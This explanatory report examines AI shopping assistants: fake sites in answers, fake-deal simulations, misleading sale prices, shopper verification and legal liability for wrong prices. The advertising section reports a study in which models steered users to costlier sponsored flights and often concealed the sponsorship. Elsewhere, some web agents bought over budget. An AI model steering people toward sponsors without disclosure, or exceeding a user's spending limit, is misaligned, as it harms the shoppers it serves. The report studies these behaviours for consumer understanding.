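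The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop across thousands of answers. The companies may have removed some of the sites, or the search results may have changed for other reasons. Google and OpenAI told reporters that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

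Podqi wrote the questions itself, so its 9% doesn't show how often ordinary shoppers see risky sites or how many lose money. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, by the security company Netcraft, reports a much lower rate, with malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 AI answers. But Netcraft counted only sites that attackers controlled, and it asked different questions, many of them about how to log in to an account. Perplexity had the worst result in both tests.

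Shops that have closed are especially easy to imitate. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next absorbed it, so it no longer has a website of its own. Futurism reports that when the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags, ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the old site. Looking for a brand's own website usually helps an assistant, but here every site that claimed to be the official one was fake.

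### Would an AI agent buy a fake deal?

Some AI agents can place orders as well as recommend products. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a simulation, run for Manic's website No Hacks, that had nine models do Christmas shopping in a total of 6,156 runs. In 37% of them, the model bought a deal that was plainly fake. Claude Opus never did, so if all nine models shopped equally often, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time.

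The large number of runs makes the 37% precise but doesn't make the simulation realistic. The models had to encounter the fake deal for the experiment to work, but most real searches probably don't lead to one. If an agent came across a fake deal on, hypothetically, 5% of its shopping trips and bought it 37% of the time, it would buy a fake deal on fewer than 2% of trips. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents actually encounter fake deals.

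Many real shoppers also complete the purchase themselves at the shop's own checkout, where they may notice that something is wrong. But the experiment could also understate the risk, because Manic's deal was meant to be obvious and a real fraudster would try to make it convincing. The result for Claude Opus shows that a model can avoid this trap, but it might not avoid a more convincing one.

An earlier simulation by Microsoft and Arizona State University had 100 buying agents and 300 selling agents trade with fake money. Sumsub (2025), which sells identity checks, reports that dishonest sellers easily deceived the buyers with tactics such as fake reviews. When the buyers received many search results, they tended to take the first acceptable offer without comparing the rest. If shopping agents do this on the open web, a fraudster would only need an acceptable offer that appears early in the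 results. OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025), an entry in a database of harm caused by AI, doesn't count the study as an incident because nobody lost anything.

### Why a "was" price needs a history

Legitimate shops can also mislead shoppers with discounts that look larger than they are. Suppose the Tarn 2 headphones cost $249 for most of the year. The shop raises the price to $299 for two weeks and then advertises them as "was $299, now $239". The advertised discount is 20%, but the buyer saves only 4% on the usual price. An assistant that reads both advertised prices correctly will still report a 20% discount.

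More assistants may now do this. Shopify has made its "original price" field available to AI shopping tools since early October 2026, according to the Taiwanese news article *黑色星期五實測抓包！AI 比價錯誤率達兩成* (林, 2026). The shop fills in this field, and Christian Baker, an analyst quoted in the article, warned that AI tools read it without knowing what the shop charged in the past, which could easily mislead shoppers. A crossed-out price on a web page has the same weakness, but a figure in a labelled field is easier for software to find and repeat.

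Consumer NZ, New Zealand's consumer organisation, has shown how little a sale label can mean. It recorded the prices of 13 products at five large chains every week for 12 weeks and published the results on 20 November 2026. News Wire's *Black Friday sales ranked, Briscoes trusted, Noel Leeming last* (2026), an article labelled as AI-written, gives the details. At the electronics chain JB Hi-Fi, a Breville coffee machine had three different sale prices, in New Zealand dollars:

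| Label | Price | Discount from the highest recorded price ($999) | Compared with the lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On sale" | $600 | 40% | – |
| "Red hot deal" | $698 | 30% | 16% more |
| "Red hot deal" | $848 | 15% | 41% more |

An assistant that found the coffee machine at $848, down from $999, could truthfully call it 15% off. It would need the price history to know that the shop had also sold the machine for $600. The price rose from $600 to $698 within a week, and the stronger label appeared with the higher price.

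Other chains had similar problems. Farmers called a washing machine a "great price" in all 12 weeks, while its price ranged from $1,248 to $1,669. Noel Leeming sold a Breville machine as a "mega deal" at $869, the highest price Consumer NZ recorded for it there. An assistant that repeated these labels would quote the shops accurately but tell the shopper nothing useful about the price.

Briscoes ranked best because its prices regularly returned to full price between sales, which made its discounts more believable. But stores with believable discounts don't always have the lowest prices. The cheapest Ninja air fryer at Briscoes cost $125, while Noel Leeming, which ranked last, sold the same model for $97.

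Thirteen products are too few to estimate how often discounts mislead, and Consumer NZ's release contained no replies from the retailers. But a larger dataset also suggests that sale prices are often ordinary. Using official New Zealand price data, the bank Westpac found that 30% to 40% of household appliances were commonly on discount at any time of year. According to Consumer NZ, New Zealand's Commerce Commission reminded retailers in 2017 that if a product is always sold at a special price, that becomes its usual price.

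The missing price history is often public. Consumer NZ's *Is it really on special?* recommends PriceSpy and PriceMe, two comparison sites that graph shops' past prices for a product. An assistant that checked one of these graphs could report that the Tarn 2 had cost $249 for most of the year, which would be more useful than either number in the advertisement.

### What advertising could do to a recommendation

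AI assistants were already carrying advertisements by 2024, when *Ads that Talk Back* described them in Microsoft's Bing Chat and noted that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe used people's chat histories to personalise them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google introduced advertisements in AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, ChatGPT's advertisements were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year.

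A clearly labelled advertisement beside an answer is easy to ignore. A greater worry is that the company running the assistant could instruct the model to favour sponsors in the answer itself. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested this by giving 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt, the hidden text in which a company tells a model how to behave, suggested but did not order that the model give priority to certain airlines that paid the company a commission. The researchers chose the sponsors at random so that the models' opinions of particular airlines wouldn't affect the results.

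A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Two other wordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

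The models also treated rich and poor users differently. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the users whose messages suggested a well-paid job, and to 49% of those who seemed to be poor. To examine this, Wu and colleagues gave the models the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted the results to an equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

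Here α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra $300 is 75% of the wealth of someone with $400, but 0.15% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. Most models took the user's money into account, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time.

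In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so these answers would have passed a test of price accuracy.

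Telling models to put the customer first didn't always help. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* found a simpler remedy in a follow-up with 12 models. When the user included a short request for a table, sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table presumably makes the cheaper fare harder to pass over.

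None of this shows that OpenAI, Google or any other company gives its assistant such instructions. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. How much the model is to blame is also debatable. A company that runs a booking service may legitimately promote its partners, and a model that follows a mild suggestion to do so is doing what its developers trained it to do. Promoting a partner without telling the customer about the sponsorship is harder to defend.

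### What OpenAI and Google say

OpenAI still says that ChatGPT's product results are not ads, but it no longer says that partnerships don't influence them. This doesn't prove that partnerships now influence the results, but the remaining statement doesn't rule it out, because a partnership could affect the order of products even if none of them were ads.

Users can't always tell whether a suggestion is an ad. The site that published Landymore's article also reported that OpenAI denied running an ad when ChatGPT unexpectedly suggested shopping at Target.

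Google does not appear to have made an equally direct statement about the products in its AI answers. Its Shopping Graph supplies both advertisements and AI answers, so a paid and an unpaid listing can show the same picture, price and rating. Shoppers can then tell them apart only by Google's label. The shared data doesn't mean that payment affects the answers.

An assistant that shows no ads can still pass on paid recommendations. Some websites rank products by how much the makers pay but present the ranking as independent, which Wu and colleagues list among the practices the FTC considers deceptive. ChatGPT often displays review sites, and if it took its top choice from a ranking that a manufacturer had paid for, OpenAI could still truthfully say that the result was not an ad.

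## Do shoppers check, and what does an error cost?

In two US surveys, 86% and 89% of people who shop with AI said they checked its information against another source. When researchers recorded people shopping, nearly all took further steps online after using AI, but perhaps only about half looked up the price on a shop's page. Someone who doesn't check will often lose little, because the checkout shows what the shop charges. But it doesn't show that the assistant quoted another shop's price too high or got a rating wrong, so shoppers may never discover these errors.

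### What shoppers say

Most of the organisations that ask shoppers about this have an interest in the answer. Product.ai, whose survey Business Journal Daily reported, is in the business of checking product claims. IAB's *When AI Guides the Shopping Journey* (2025) comes from the trade body for online advertising, which benefits if shoppers visit more pages with advertisements. Rithum's *Shoppers are verifying elsewhere (away from brands and retailer sites)* urges brands to improve the product data they send to other sites, and Rithum sells software for doing this. Adobe's *Quarterly AI Traffic Report* (2026) is aimed at retailers who might buy Adobe's products. The research firm Gartner's survey (2026) and the one in Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* are less open to this objection.

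| Survey | Sample | Checking | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product.ai | US online shoppers, number not given | 86% of AI users check before buying | AI ranks sixth of seven sources |
| IAB | 600 US consumers, plus 150 whose shopping it recorded | 89% check with other sources | 46% fully trusted AI's recommendations |
| Gartner | 846 US consumers | 54% of AI users had to check everything | – |
| Rithum | 1,046 US and UK online shoppers | 64% of those aged 18 to 27 are likely to buy without checking | 53% trust AI as much as brands' websites |
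| Adobe | Over 5,000 US consumers | 50% click the assistant's links when shopping | 66% trust AI to be accurate |
| Which? | 4,189 UK adults | – | 47% of those who search with AI trust it |

The figures for checking conflict less than they seem to. Gartner's 54% is for people who had to check all the information, a stricter condition than checking some of it. Rithum asked how likely people were to buy without checking, and someone who usually checks may sometimes buy without doing so. Rithum's article later applies the 64% to shoppers in general, although that figure is only for the youngest group.

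EMARKETER's *AI product recommendations still require trust-building across channels* reports that only 14% of AI users trust a recommendation enough to buy. This figure seems to come from subtracting Product.ai's 86% from 100%. But checking a price doesn't prove distrust, since people also check prices they expect to be right.

Product.ai also asked how much people would spend on an AI recommendation without consulting another source. Of all shoppers, 42% set their limit below $25 and more than 60% set it at $50 or less. Only 5% would spend over $500.

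Surveys of AI users leave out many of the most wary people. In a Bank of America survey, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping, and distrust was one of the reasons (described in Sataua, 2026, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*).

In Adobe's survey, 79% of AI shoppers felt more confident in a purchase after using an assistant, and 69% said they were less likely to return the item. IAB found a similar figure for confidence, 77%. These results are not evidence that the answers were right, because a shopper who never discovers that a price was wrong will feel as confident as one who got the right price.

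In September 2025, Which? surveyed trust in AI tools and tested the quality of their answers. It asked six tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of them, so Which? had 228 answers. Its experts rated each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Perplexity came first with 71 and Meta AI last with 55. ChatGPT, the most widely used tool in the survey, came second to last with 64.

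In a question about how to invest the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, Which? deliberately gave the allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000. About a third of the people surveyed believed that AI uses authoritative sources, but an AI Overview about when to book flights relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread.

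The test shows that a tool's popularity was a poor guide to its quality. However, its scores aren't accuracy rates, none of the published examples concerns a product's price, and the companies have since replaced the models. Trust was higher among frequent users, at 65%. They may have had good experiences or not noticed the errors.

### What shoppers do

The best evidence on behaviour also comes from IAB. With the research firm Talk Shoppe, it had 150 US users of AI record their screens and explain what they were doing in more than 450 shopping sessions. On average they took 1.6 steps online before using AI and 3.8 afterwards, and 95% took at least one further step before they felt sure about the purchase.

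Shoppers who take a further step don't necessarily check the price. IAB reports that 78% of shoppers visited a retailer or marketplace at some point to confirm details, and that 76% of those who arrived from AI looked at prices and deals. If the two figures describe the same people, about 59% of shoppers checked a price on a shop's page. But IAB reports that only 50% visited such a site after using AI, which would reduce the share to 38%. Only 41% of those who arrived from AI looked at reviews and ratings, which by the same calculation would be 21% to 32% of shoppers.

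People checked more when the product cost more. After using AI, they typically took one or two steps for products under $50, two or three for products from $50 to $199, and four to six for anything more expensive. For a cheap product, the only step may have been the purchase.

The participants knew that researchers would watch the recordings, which may have made them more careful than usual. Rithum's survey also seems to contradict IAB's result, because only 5% of its shoppers named retailers' and brands' sites as the place where they verify a recommendation. Search engines came first at 28%, followed by online reviews at 19%. However, Rithum seems to have allowed only one answer, whereas IAB recorded every site in a session. Someone who searches on Google, reads reviews and opens the shop's page would count as a search user in Rithum's survey and as a visitor to a retailer in IAB's.

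It is less clear how often shoppers open an answer's sources. Half of the AI shoppers in Adobe's survey say they click the assistant's links, and 32% of IAB's participants went straight from AI to a shop. In *Can you trust AI?*, an article about the Which? test, Laughlin assumes that people generally don't read the sources. There seem to be no public records of how often shoppers click the link beside a price, although the companies that run the assistants could presumably count this.

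Retailers' traffic data cover only people who clicked a link in an assistant's answer, so they miss some shoppers who check. As GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) points out, a shopper can read an answer, open the retailer's app and type in the model number. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visitors from AI links stayed on US retail sites 94% longer than other visitors and viewed 47% more pages per visit, up from 36% and 2% a year earlier. Some of that extra time may have gone into checking the assistant's answer, but people who are interested in a product also stay longer.

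### How wrong advice affects trust

Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and two colleagues tested how people react to wrong advice from a shopping assistant, publishing the experiment in the Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research in August 2026. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that they first interviewed 25 people in 15 European countries who had encountered AI errors while shopping online. They then had 590 people from the same countries read a short scenario in which an assistant recommended a product. The recommendation was accurate for some participants and false for others, and some also saw a notice about how the system worked.

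Participants who read the false recommendation felt much more strongly that the assistant had failed to meet their expectations, scoring an average of 4.48 against 2.18. People with higher scores were more sceptical, rated the assistant as less competent and adjusted their trust more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to buy the product or keep using the assistant, and more likely to criticise it to others. Once the researchers accounted for this change in trust, the false recommendation had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

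The first result is stronger than the rest because the researchers decided at random who read the false recommendation, but not how much trust each person lost. People who disliked the product or AI in general might have reported both less trust and less interest in buying, even if neither caused the other. The participants were all English-speaking volunteers recruited online, and they stated their intentions about an imaginary purchase.

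The notice about the system did not significantly soften people's reaction to a false recommendation. In the interviews, people cared less about apologies than about changes that would prevent the next error, but the researchers didn't test any such change.

An error can reduce trust in this way only if the shopper notices it. An assistant that makes plausible errors may therefore keep its users' trust longer than one that makes fewer but more obvious errors.

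Brands can lose trust too, even when the assistant made the mistake. In Rithum's survey, 58% of shoppers said they trusted a brand less if an AI recommendation contained wrong information about its product, and 16% said they abandoned the purchase.

### What each kind of error costs

The cost of a wrong price is usually smaller than the error itself. It is the difference between what the shopper pays and what they would have paid with the right information, plus any wasted time. Suppose the maker of the invented Tarn 2 headphones charges $249 and another shop charges $239:

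| Error | What the shopper does | Shopper's loss | Does the shopper find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's price quoted as $199, which is too low | Goes to the maker and sees $249 | A few minutes, or $10 if they buy there anyway | Yes, before paying |
| Other shop's price quoted as $289, which is too high | Buys from the maker for $249 | $10 | Probably never |
| Rating quoted as 4.6 instead of 4.1 | Buys a pair they would have passed over | Up to the full price, if they can't return it | Probably never |

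Both wrong prices are off by $50, but the shopper loses no more than $10 and a few minutes either way. The other shop may lose a sale to the maker in both cases. Shoppers who see $249 instead of $199 can still go back and compare, but they have no reason to look at the other shop if they believe it charges $289.

A quoted price that is much too high can stop shoppers from buying a product they can afford. A shopper with $1,500 to spend could have bought the Heathcotes barbecue in Keetrax's test for $1,047, but would have ruled it out at the $4,299 that Google AI Mode quoted. Heathcotes would have no record of the lost sale, because a shopper who never visits doesn't appear in its traffic data.

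For the same reason, Adobe's sales data can't show that wrong prices do retailers no harm. On Cyber Monday, visits from AI links led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits. But shoppers put off by a wrongly high price probably never visited the retailer's site, so the data doesn't count them as lost sales.

Wrong ratings are the hardest errors to discover, because fewer shoppers check them and no later stage of the purchase corrects them. Someone who buys headphones because of a 4.6 rating and dislikes them will probably blame the headphones or bad luck. Even the best-rated products disappoint some buyers, so one bad experience is little reason to suspect the rating.

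### When is a check worth the time?

Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of checking. Product.ai's error rate of 15% and median error of $300 give an expected loss of $45. If a shopper values their time at $24 an hour, a two-minute check costs 80 cents, so they should clearly check.

For most purchases, $45 is far too high. The $300 is the size of a typical error among the products that Product.ai tested, not the amount a shopper loses. In Keetrax's small test, half of the wrong prices were too low, and a shopper at the shop's own checkout would see the real price before paying. Suppose that a price quoted too low wastes ten minutes, worth $4, and that one quoted too high leads the shopper to spend $50 more elsewhere. The expected loss is then

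0.15 × (½ × $4 + ½ × $50) = $4.05

This is less than a tenth of $45 but still five times the cost of a two-minute check.

However, $3.75 of the $4.05 comes from prices quoted too high, and the shopper won't find those by opening the recommended shop's page. They have to open the pages of the shops that looked more expensive. If there are three, checking them takes six minutes and costs $2.40, so it is still worthwhile.

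For a $20 cable, a price quoted too high might cost the shopper only $2. The expected loss would then be 45 cents, less than the cost of the check. Shoppers who check expensive products but not cheap ones are therefore behaving sensibly.

The 15% can be too low when an assistant picks the cheapest of several offers, because a price quoted too low is more likely to be picked. Suppose five shops all charge $249 for the Tarn 2, and each quoted price independently has a 7.5% chance of being too low. The "cheapest" offer is wrong if at least one of the five quotes is too low, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.925⁵, or about 32%. The effect is weaker when shops' real prices differ, but an unusually low price is still more worth checking than the others.

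The checkout also doesn't protect a shopper who has the wrong product. If an assistant confuses the Tarn 2 with the Tarn 2 Lite and links to the Lite at $149, the checkout will show $149 too. The shopper has to check the model name and condition as well as the price.

### When an assistant does the buying

An assistant that buys on a shopper's behalf can remove the protection of the checkout, because the shopper may no longer see it. If the assistant pays without comparing the total with the price it quoted, a price quoted too low costs the shopper the whole difference. With the same assumptions as before and a difference of $300, the expected loss becomes

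0.15 × (½ × $300 + ½ × $50) = $26.25

or more than six times as much, unless the shopper can return the product.

A spending limit restores much of the protection. If the assistant may pay no more than $10 above the quoted price, it has to stop when the checkout price exceeds that limit. Setting the limit in the payment system is safer than putting it in the shopper's instructions, since some web agents in *AgenticShop* noticed that a product was over budget and chose it anyway. A limit doesn't help if the assistant has overlooked a cheaper offer, relied on a wrong rating or picked the wrong model of a product.

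Few shoppers want to let AI make the final decision. In a Morgan Stanley survey of about 2,000 US consumers, 52% planned to use AI to look for holiday deals, but only 3% would let it buy on its own (24/7 Wall St., *Holiday Sales Will Rise in 2026, but Shoppers Are Buying Less*, 2026). Most of the 1,000 holiday shoppers in a Samsung Ads survey wanted to review purchases made with AI's help (Jarboe, *Shoppers Let AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows*, 2026).

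How much it helps for shoppers to check an order depends on what the assistant shows them. If they see only a picture and a total, they can catch a price that is too high for them, but not a refurbished item or an unknown seller. To catch problems like these, they need to see the exact model, its condition, the seller and the delivery charge before they approve the order.

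## Who is legally responsible for a wrong price?

A retailer is generally legally responsible for what its own chatbot tells customers, but it seldom has to sell at a price the chatbot got wrong. When an independent assistant such as ChatGPT gives the wrong price for a shop's product, the shop normally owes the shopper nothing, and the law is unsettled on whether the company that runs the assistant owes anything. The law is least clear when an assistant buys something for more than the shopper expected.

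| Case | Can the shopper insist on the price? | Who made the statement? | Who risks a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's own assistant misquotes its price | Usually not, but a shopper who relied on it and lost money may get compensation | The shop | The shop |
| An independent assistant misquotes a shop | No | Probably the assistant's company, especially if no source contains the price | Probably the assistant's company, though no court seems to have ruled on a price |
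| An assistant buys at an unexpected price | Probably not, if the shop stated its price correctly | The assistant's company for the quote, the shop for the checkout price | The assistant's company, if it misled the shopper |

### When a shop's own chatbot is wrong

The best-known decision concerns an Air Canada chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver at the reduced fare for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

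Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and argued it without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found for Moffatt on every point.

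Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

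The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages for the difference between the full and reduced fares, plus interest and fees. Two arithmetic errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. The tribunal understated the total price of the two tickets by C$10 and overstated the cost of one reduced fare by C$10.

The *Moffatt* decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it isn't a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable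 denial of liability* (2024), so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never produced the relevant part. The tribunal therefore didn't decide whether a company's terms can exclude liability for its chatbot's mistakes.

Moffatt's position also differed from most shoppers', because the chatbot had promised money back after the purchase and the checkout couldn't reveal that the promise was wrong. Suppose the chatbot run by the maker of the Tarn 2, our invented headphones, quotes $199 but the checkout charges $249. A shopper who pays $249 knows the real price and can hardly claim to have relied on the $199 quote. The reasoning in *Moffatt* is more useful for terms that matter only after payment, such as refunds, cashback and price-match promises.

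The shopper can't usually force the maker to sell at $199 either. In common-law countries, an advertised price is normally an invitation to make an offer, and the shop can refuse that offer. According to Consumer Protection, a New Zealand government website, a shop that displays a wrong price by genuine mistake doesn't have to sell at that price. But once the sale is complete, the shop can't ask for the difference unless the buyer knew about the mistake and the price was much too low. The website's example is a buyer who pays $300 online for a television that should have cost $500.

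A chatbot that negotiates with one customer and agrees on a figure comes closer to making a binding offer than an advertisement does. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. The dispute didn't produce a court decision, and there seems to be no later ruling on a price or discount stated by a shop's chatbot.

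Regulators have taken much the same view as Rivers. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the software. Businesses must answer questions about prices accurately, check their agents regularly and correct problems quickly.

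New Zealand's Commerce Commission followed on 18 November with guidance on chatbots, AI-written product descriptions and automated pricing, including tools from outside suppliers. Its deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said, "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility," quoted in Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026). The guidance creates no new law, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The Commission also warns businesses that an AI tool's output isn't necessarily evidence for a claim, so a shop can't defend a wrong price by showing that its software produced it.

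### The rules on misleading prices and reviews

Consumer law in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and New Zealand forbids businesses to mislead shoppers about prices. These are the main rules:

| Place | Prices | Fake reviews | Highest penalties for a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false price information that is likely to affect a buying decision | Businesses may not commission fake reviews, or present reviews as coming from real buyers without reasonable checks | For violations across several countries, a maximum of at least 4% of turnover there |
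| UK | The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading price information | The same act bans fake reviews and requires publishers of reviews to take reasonable steps against them | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| US | The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices | A rule in force since October 2024 bans creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-made ones | Over $50,000 for each violation of the review rule |
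| New Zealand | The Fair Trading Act 1986 bans misleading conduct and false statements about prices | The general bans cover them | NZ$600,000 for each breach |

A single wrong price won't necessarily lead to a penalty. Consumer Protection distinguishes an occasional genuine error from consistently advertising the wrong price, which breaches New Zealand's act. A chatbot can repeat one mistake to thousands of people before anybody notices, so a shop that doesn't monitor its chatbot could soon be consistently advertising the wrong price.

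The EU may soon replace its directive, which each country has to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission proposed this regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026 (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that it would keep the substance of the existing rules and add nearly twenty new obligations for digital services. The directive remains the law for now, as the act was still a proposal on 23 November (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026) and the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on it.

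The US regulator, the FTC, does not appear to have published a guide to AI agents like the British and New Zealand ones, and its approach to AI has changed. In September 2024 it settled a case against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce reviews for businesses. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the Commerce Commission's *Navigating the rise of AI* (2025). In December 2025 the FTC set aside the resulting order, partly because it considered it a burden on AI innovation. The rule against fake reviews remained in force, so a shop that publishes them still risks a penalty, but a company whose general writing tool produced them faces less risk.

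### When an independent assistant misquotes a shop

Suppose ChatGPT tells a shopper that the maker sells the Tarn 2 for $199, when the real price is $249. The shopper can't hold the maker to $199, because the maker never stated that price. If the maker had sent OpenAI the wrong price in its product feed, the error would be the maker's own, much like a misprint in a catalogue, but the maker could still refuse to sell at that price.

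If the mistake arose inside ChatGPT, the complaint has to be against OpenAI, which might reply that it doesn't sell headphones. EU law gives this argument some support, because the directive covers only practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. OpenAI could compare itself to the newspaper publisher in a 2013 case. The EU's Court of Justice held that a competitor couldn't rely on the directive against the publisher over articles that sponsors had paid for, because the publisher wasn't promoting its own product.

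The best answer to this argument is that the assistant is itself a service that people use to decide where to buy. The CMA's guidance includes a very similar example, a business whose AI agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the agent's results to be accurate, and expects the business to disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks results and whether it has links with suppliers. These duties apply even if the business doesn't sell the goods.

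A company could argue that its general-purpose chatbot isn't a comparison service, but that is harder to defend when the chatbot shows several shops' offers and labels one "Best price". But the CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, so a court could disagree with it.

The argument looks weaker in New Zealand. Section 9 of the Fair Trading Act prohibits "a person" from engaging in misleading conduct, according to Parry Field's *Understanding Misleading or Deceptive Conduct under the Fair Trading Act*. The person must be acting in trade but doesn't have to be the seller. Being based abroad isn't a complete defence either. The *Fair Trading Act 1986* has a section on conduct outside New Zealand, and the Commerce Commission's *News and updates* reports that on 24 November 2026 the Court of Appeal dismissed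 an appeal by Viagogo, a global ticket reseller that had repeatedly misled New Zealanders. The US ban on deceptive practices isn't limited to sellers either. Still, no court in any of these places seems to have applied these rules to a price that an independent assistant got wrong.

### Is the answer somebody else's content?

An assistant's company may also argue that it only passes on what other websites have published. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, but not of content they helped to create or develop. The protection fits a price copied unchanged from a shop's feed better than one the model made up, because nobody else provided the made-up price. No American court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to a price in an assistant's answer.

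A German court has considered a similar argument under EU law in a case about reputation. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of these claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

Google argued that it merely displayed information from third parties, and that search engines have to act only when somebody reports an obvious violation. The court rejected this for three main reasons. The overviews reworded and restructured the search results. They connected the publishers with other companies although none of the linked pages did so, and the first source didn't even mention the publishers. If Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no other website had made those claims.

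These reasons apply much better to some wrong prices than to others:

| What the assistant does | How well the Munich reasoning fits |
|---|---|
| Invents $199 for the Tarn 2 | Very well, because no source contains the price and nobody else made the claim |
| Gives the Tarn 2 Lite's price as the Tarn 2's | Well, because the source is right and the assistant created the mistake |
| Repeats an old price from a magazine in a written answer | Less well, because the price has a source |
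| Shows a wrong price from the shop's own feed on a product card | Poorly, because the shop supplied the price and the assistant only displays it |

The court didn't decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. A shop that finds its price misquoted should therefore report it and keep a copy of the report, so that the assistant's company can't argue that it didn't know.

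The ruling is a preliminary injunction and may not last. Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Google told The Decoder that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The ruling protects companies' reputations, and quoting too high a price for headphones doesn't normally damage anyone's reputation.

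An earlier German case may be more relevant to a shop whose price is misquoted. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. A shop that loses customers because an assistant quotes four times its real price might try this argument, but a shopper couldn't, because this type of claim protects businesses.

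### Does a warning protect the company?

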